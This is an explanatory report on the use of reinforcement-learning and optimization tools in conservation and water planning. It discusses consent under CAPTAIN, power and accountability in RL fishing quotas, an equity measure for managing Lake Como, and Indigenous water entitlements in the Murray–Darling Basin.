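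CAPTAIN's small size could also help protect those records. Silvestro and colleagues note that people could run the program on a local computer without an internet connection, so maps of hunting grounds or private opinions would not have to leave the community.

Updating a plan leaves residents less certain about their land, though. Under a fixed plan, they know whether their land is included, while a program that adds places every year may select land that the last plan left out. Each addition needs its own consent process, but the simulation moves straight to the next step without allowing time for one.

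In *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) argue that reinforcement learning programs give power to the people who define the problem. Their main example is a program that sets a fishing quota. Its only input is the number of fish in the sea, its only action is to set the size of the annual catch, and its reward is the harvest. An official who accepts this setup can approve or reject a quota, but the program will never recommend closing one bay to trawlers for a season, because its designers did not include that action.

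Chapman and colleagues distinguish the power to make a decision from the power to set its agenda and the power to shape what people take for granted. A software developer may gain the last two even if ministers still make the decisions. CAPTAIN's simulation, for example, treats all human disturbance as harmful. A community that has burned grassland for generations to keep it open might dispute that, but changing α would not change how the simulated grass responds to fire.

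Private companies could gain power in this way if governments come to depend on their systems. The 2026 CAPTAIN proposal has five authors, three of whom list an affiliation with Captain Technologies, a London company. The software is publicly available and the proposal calls for open-source tools. This reduces the risk, but an agency may still need the developers' help to train and run a model.

Accountability is the other concern. If an agency follows a program's quotas and the fishery collapses, the agency may blame the developer, and the developer may say that nobody could have foreseen what the program would learn. Chapman and colleagues worry that this would make negligence hard to prove, since a court may ask whether the harm was foreseeable. They recommend independent audits, open code and data, records of how developers trained the program, clear legal responsibility, and involving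 affected communities in defining the problem.

Much of this argument applies to Marxan too. People who use Marxan also choose the costs, the targets and the possible actions, and Chapman and colleagues partly accept this point when they write that these issues are not specific to reinforcement learning. But anybody with the inputs can recalculate Marxan's score by hand, while it may be unclear why a neural network chose one valley over another. An auditor can still rerun the network after changing one input, which is often enough to find out whether a village's absence from the data affected the result.

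In 2022, Chapman and colleagues described reinforcement learning in environmental policy as mostly proposed rather than used. Xu and colleagues found that AI was already used to manage conservation areas, most often for monitoring and less often for choosing actions. Both accounts are too old to show which systems agencies use in 2026. CAPTAIN and the Lake Malawi program were tested only on computers, so the tests can't show how officials or residents would respond to the plans.

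### Sharing the water of Lake Como

Water planners have used similar methods to look for fairer ways to run a reservoir. *Operationalizing equity in multipurpose water systems* (Yang, Giuliani and Castelletti, 2023) studied Lake Como in northern Italy, whose outflow irrigates about 1,300 square kilometres of farmland. The operator decides each day how much water to release. Storing more in spring helps farmers in summer, but a full lake is more likely to flood the city of Como.

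The researchers trained rules that use the lake's level, the previous day's inflow and the time of year to set how much water to release each day. They scored each rule from 0 to 1 on how reliably it prevented floods, supplied irrigation, kept the lake high enough for recreation and kept the river close to its natural flow. The historical approach accounts mainly for floods and irrigation.

They measured equity by dividing the standard deviation of the four scores by their average:

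ζ = σ/μ

A value of 0 means all four scores are equal. The researchers then ran the program with and without this measure and counted the rules that scored above 0.85 for every purpose.

| What the program optimized | Rules above 0.85 for every purpose | Share of all rules found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Floods and irrigation | 0 | 0% |
| Floods, irrigation and equity | 47 | 15.8% |
| All four purposes | 30 | 4.3% |
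| All four purposes and equity | 49 | 6.1% |

The jump from 0 to 47 overstates the effect of equity alone, because the equity measure also brought recreation and the river into a calculation that had left them out. The increase from 30 to 49 is a better test, since both versions included all four purposes. It suggests that an equity measure can help a program find compromises it would otherwise miss.

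The result depended on how the researchers put the four purposes on a common scale. If flood scores range from 0.7 to 1.0 and river scores from 0.6 to 0.9, then 0.85 is close to the best possible score for the river but only in the middle of the range for flood control. The equity measure tended to favour the river with the original scores and flood control after rescaling. Yang and colleagues therefore want stakeholders to help define the measure. The worst-off rule also depends on how residents' scores are scaled, so stakeholders should help define it too.

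Like the Gini coefficient, ζ can rate an equal outcome above an unequal one that is better for every purpose. Four scores of 0.5 give a perfect 0, while scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give about 0.05. The researchers limited this problem by keeping the separate purposes visible, so that the operator could compare many rules instead of accepting the one with the lowest ζ.

The study measures equity between uses of water, so it doesn't show how fairly water is shared among people. An irrigation score of 0.9 could mean that every farmer received 90% of the water needed, or that most received all of it and one district received none. Zatarain-Salazar, Oliehoek and Murukannaiah built a toolkit, MORL4Water, for testing AI planners on models of real river systems, including the Nile and the Susquehanna, because research often relies on simplified problems. More realistic models would test the programs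 better, but human planners would still have to decide which groups of people to count separately.

In the Lake Como model, farming districts' existing water rights determine how much water goes into the irrigation canals. This protects people who already have rights, but an optimizer built around existing rights can make the exclusion of everyone else permanent.

### Who holds water in the Murray–Darling Basin

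Australia's Murray–Darling Basin shows how large that exclusion can be without any AI. Water users there hold entitlements to a share of the available water and can trade them in a market worth billions of dollars. Colonisation and settler irrigation had dispossessed Aboriginal people of land and water long before this market existed.

Hartwig, Markham and Jackson (2021), in *Benchmarking Indigenous water holdings in the Murray-Darling Basin*, estimated that Indigenous organisations and people held at most 0.17% of the surface water that users may take and 0.02% of the groundwater, although Indigenous people made up 5.3% of the population. Their entitlements were worth A$19.2 million, or 0.12% of the market.

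The Australian Water Association's *Study finds Indigenous water market inequality rising* reports that Aboriginal people's water allocations in the New South Wales part of the Basin fell by 17% over a decade, although they made up nearly 10% of the population there.

An AI planner could share water in this system efficiently and seem fair without changing these proportions. Suppose a drought halves the supply and the program gives every holder half of their entitlement. An irrigation company with 10,000 megalitres gets 5,000, and an Aboriginal corporation with 20 gets 10. Each receives 50% of its entitlement, so ζ is 0. The same allocation could be extremely unequal if measured by water per person, or by what each community needs to care for its rivers. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the program accepts the old distribution as its starting point or treats it as a problem.

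The Australian government has tried to change the starting point by buying water. It announced A$40 million for this in 2018 and raised the sum to A$100 million in 2023, according to the federal environment department (DCCEEW) page *Murray–Darling Basin Aboriginal Water Entitlements Program*. The first purchase, in May 2025, was for 200 megalitres, less than 1% of the 25,000 megalitres the department estimates the full budget could buy.

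A directorate of Traditional Owners makes all the purchasing decisions. It looks for water that can earn income to reinvest, and for ways to share the benefits with nations whose own rivers have no water for sale. But the federal government holds the water until First Nations and the department agree on a permanent arrangement. Inside Water's *How will the Basin Plan review reshape First Nations participation?* reports that First Nations' water rights have long been separate from the Basin's main water plan, and that a 2026 review is reconsidering this. An optimizer could help the directorate compare the entitlements on sale, but it would need the directorate's own account of what the water is for.
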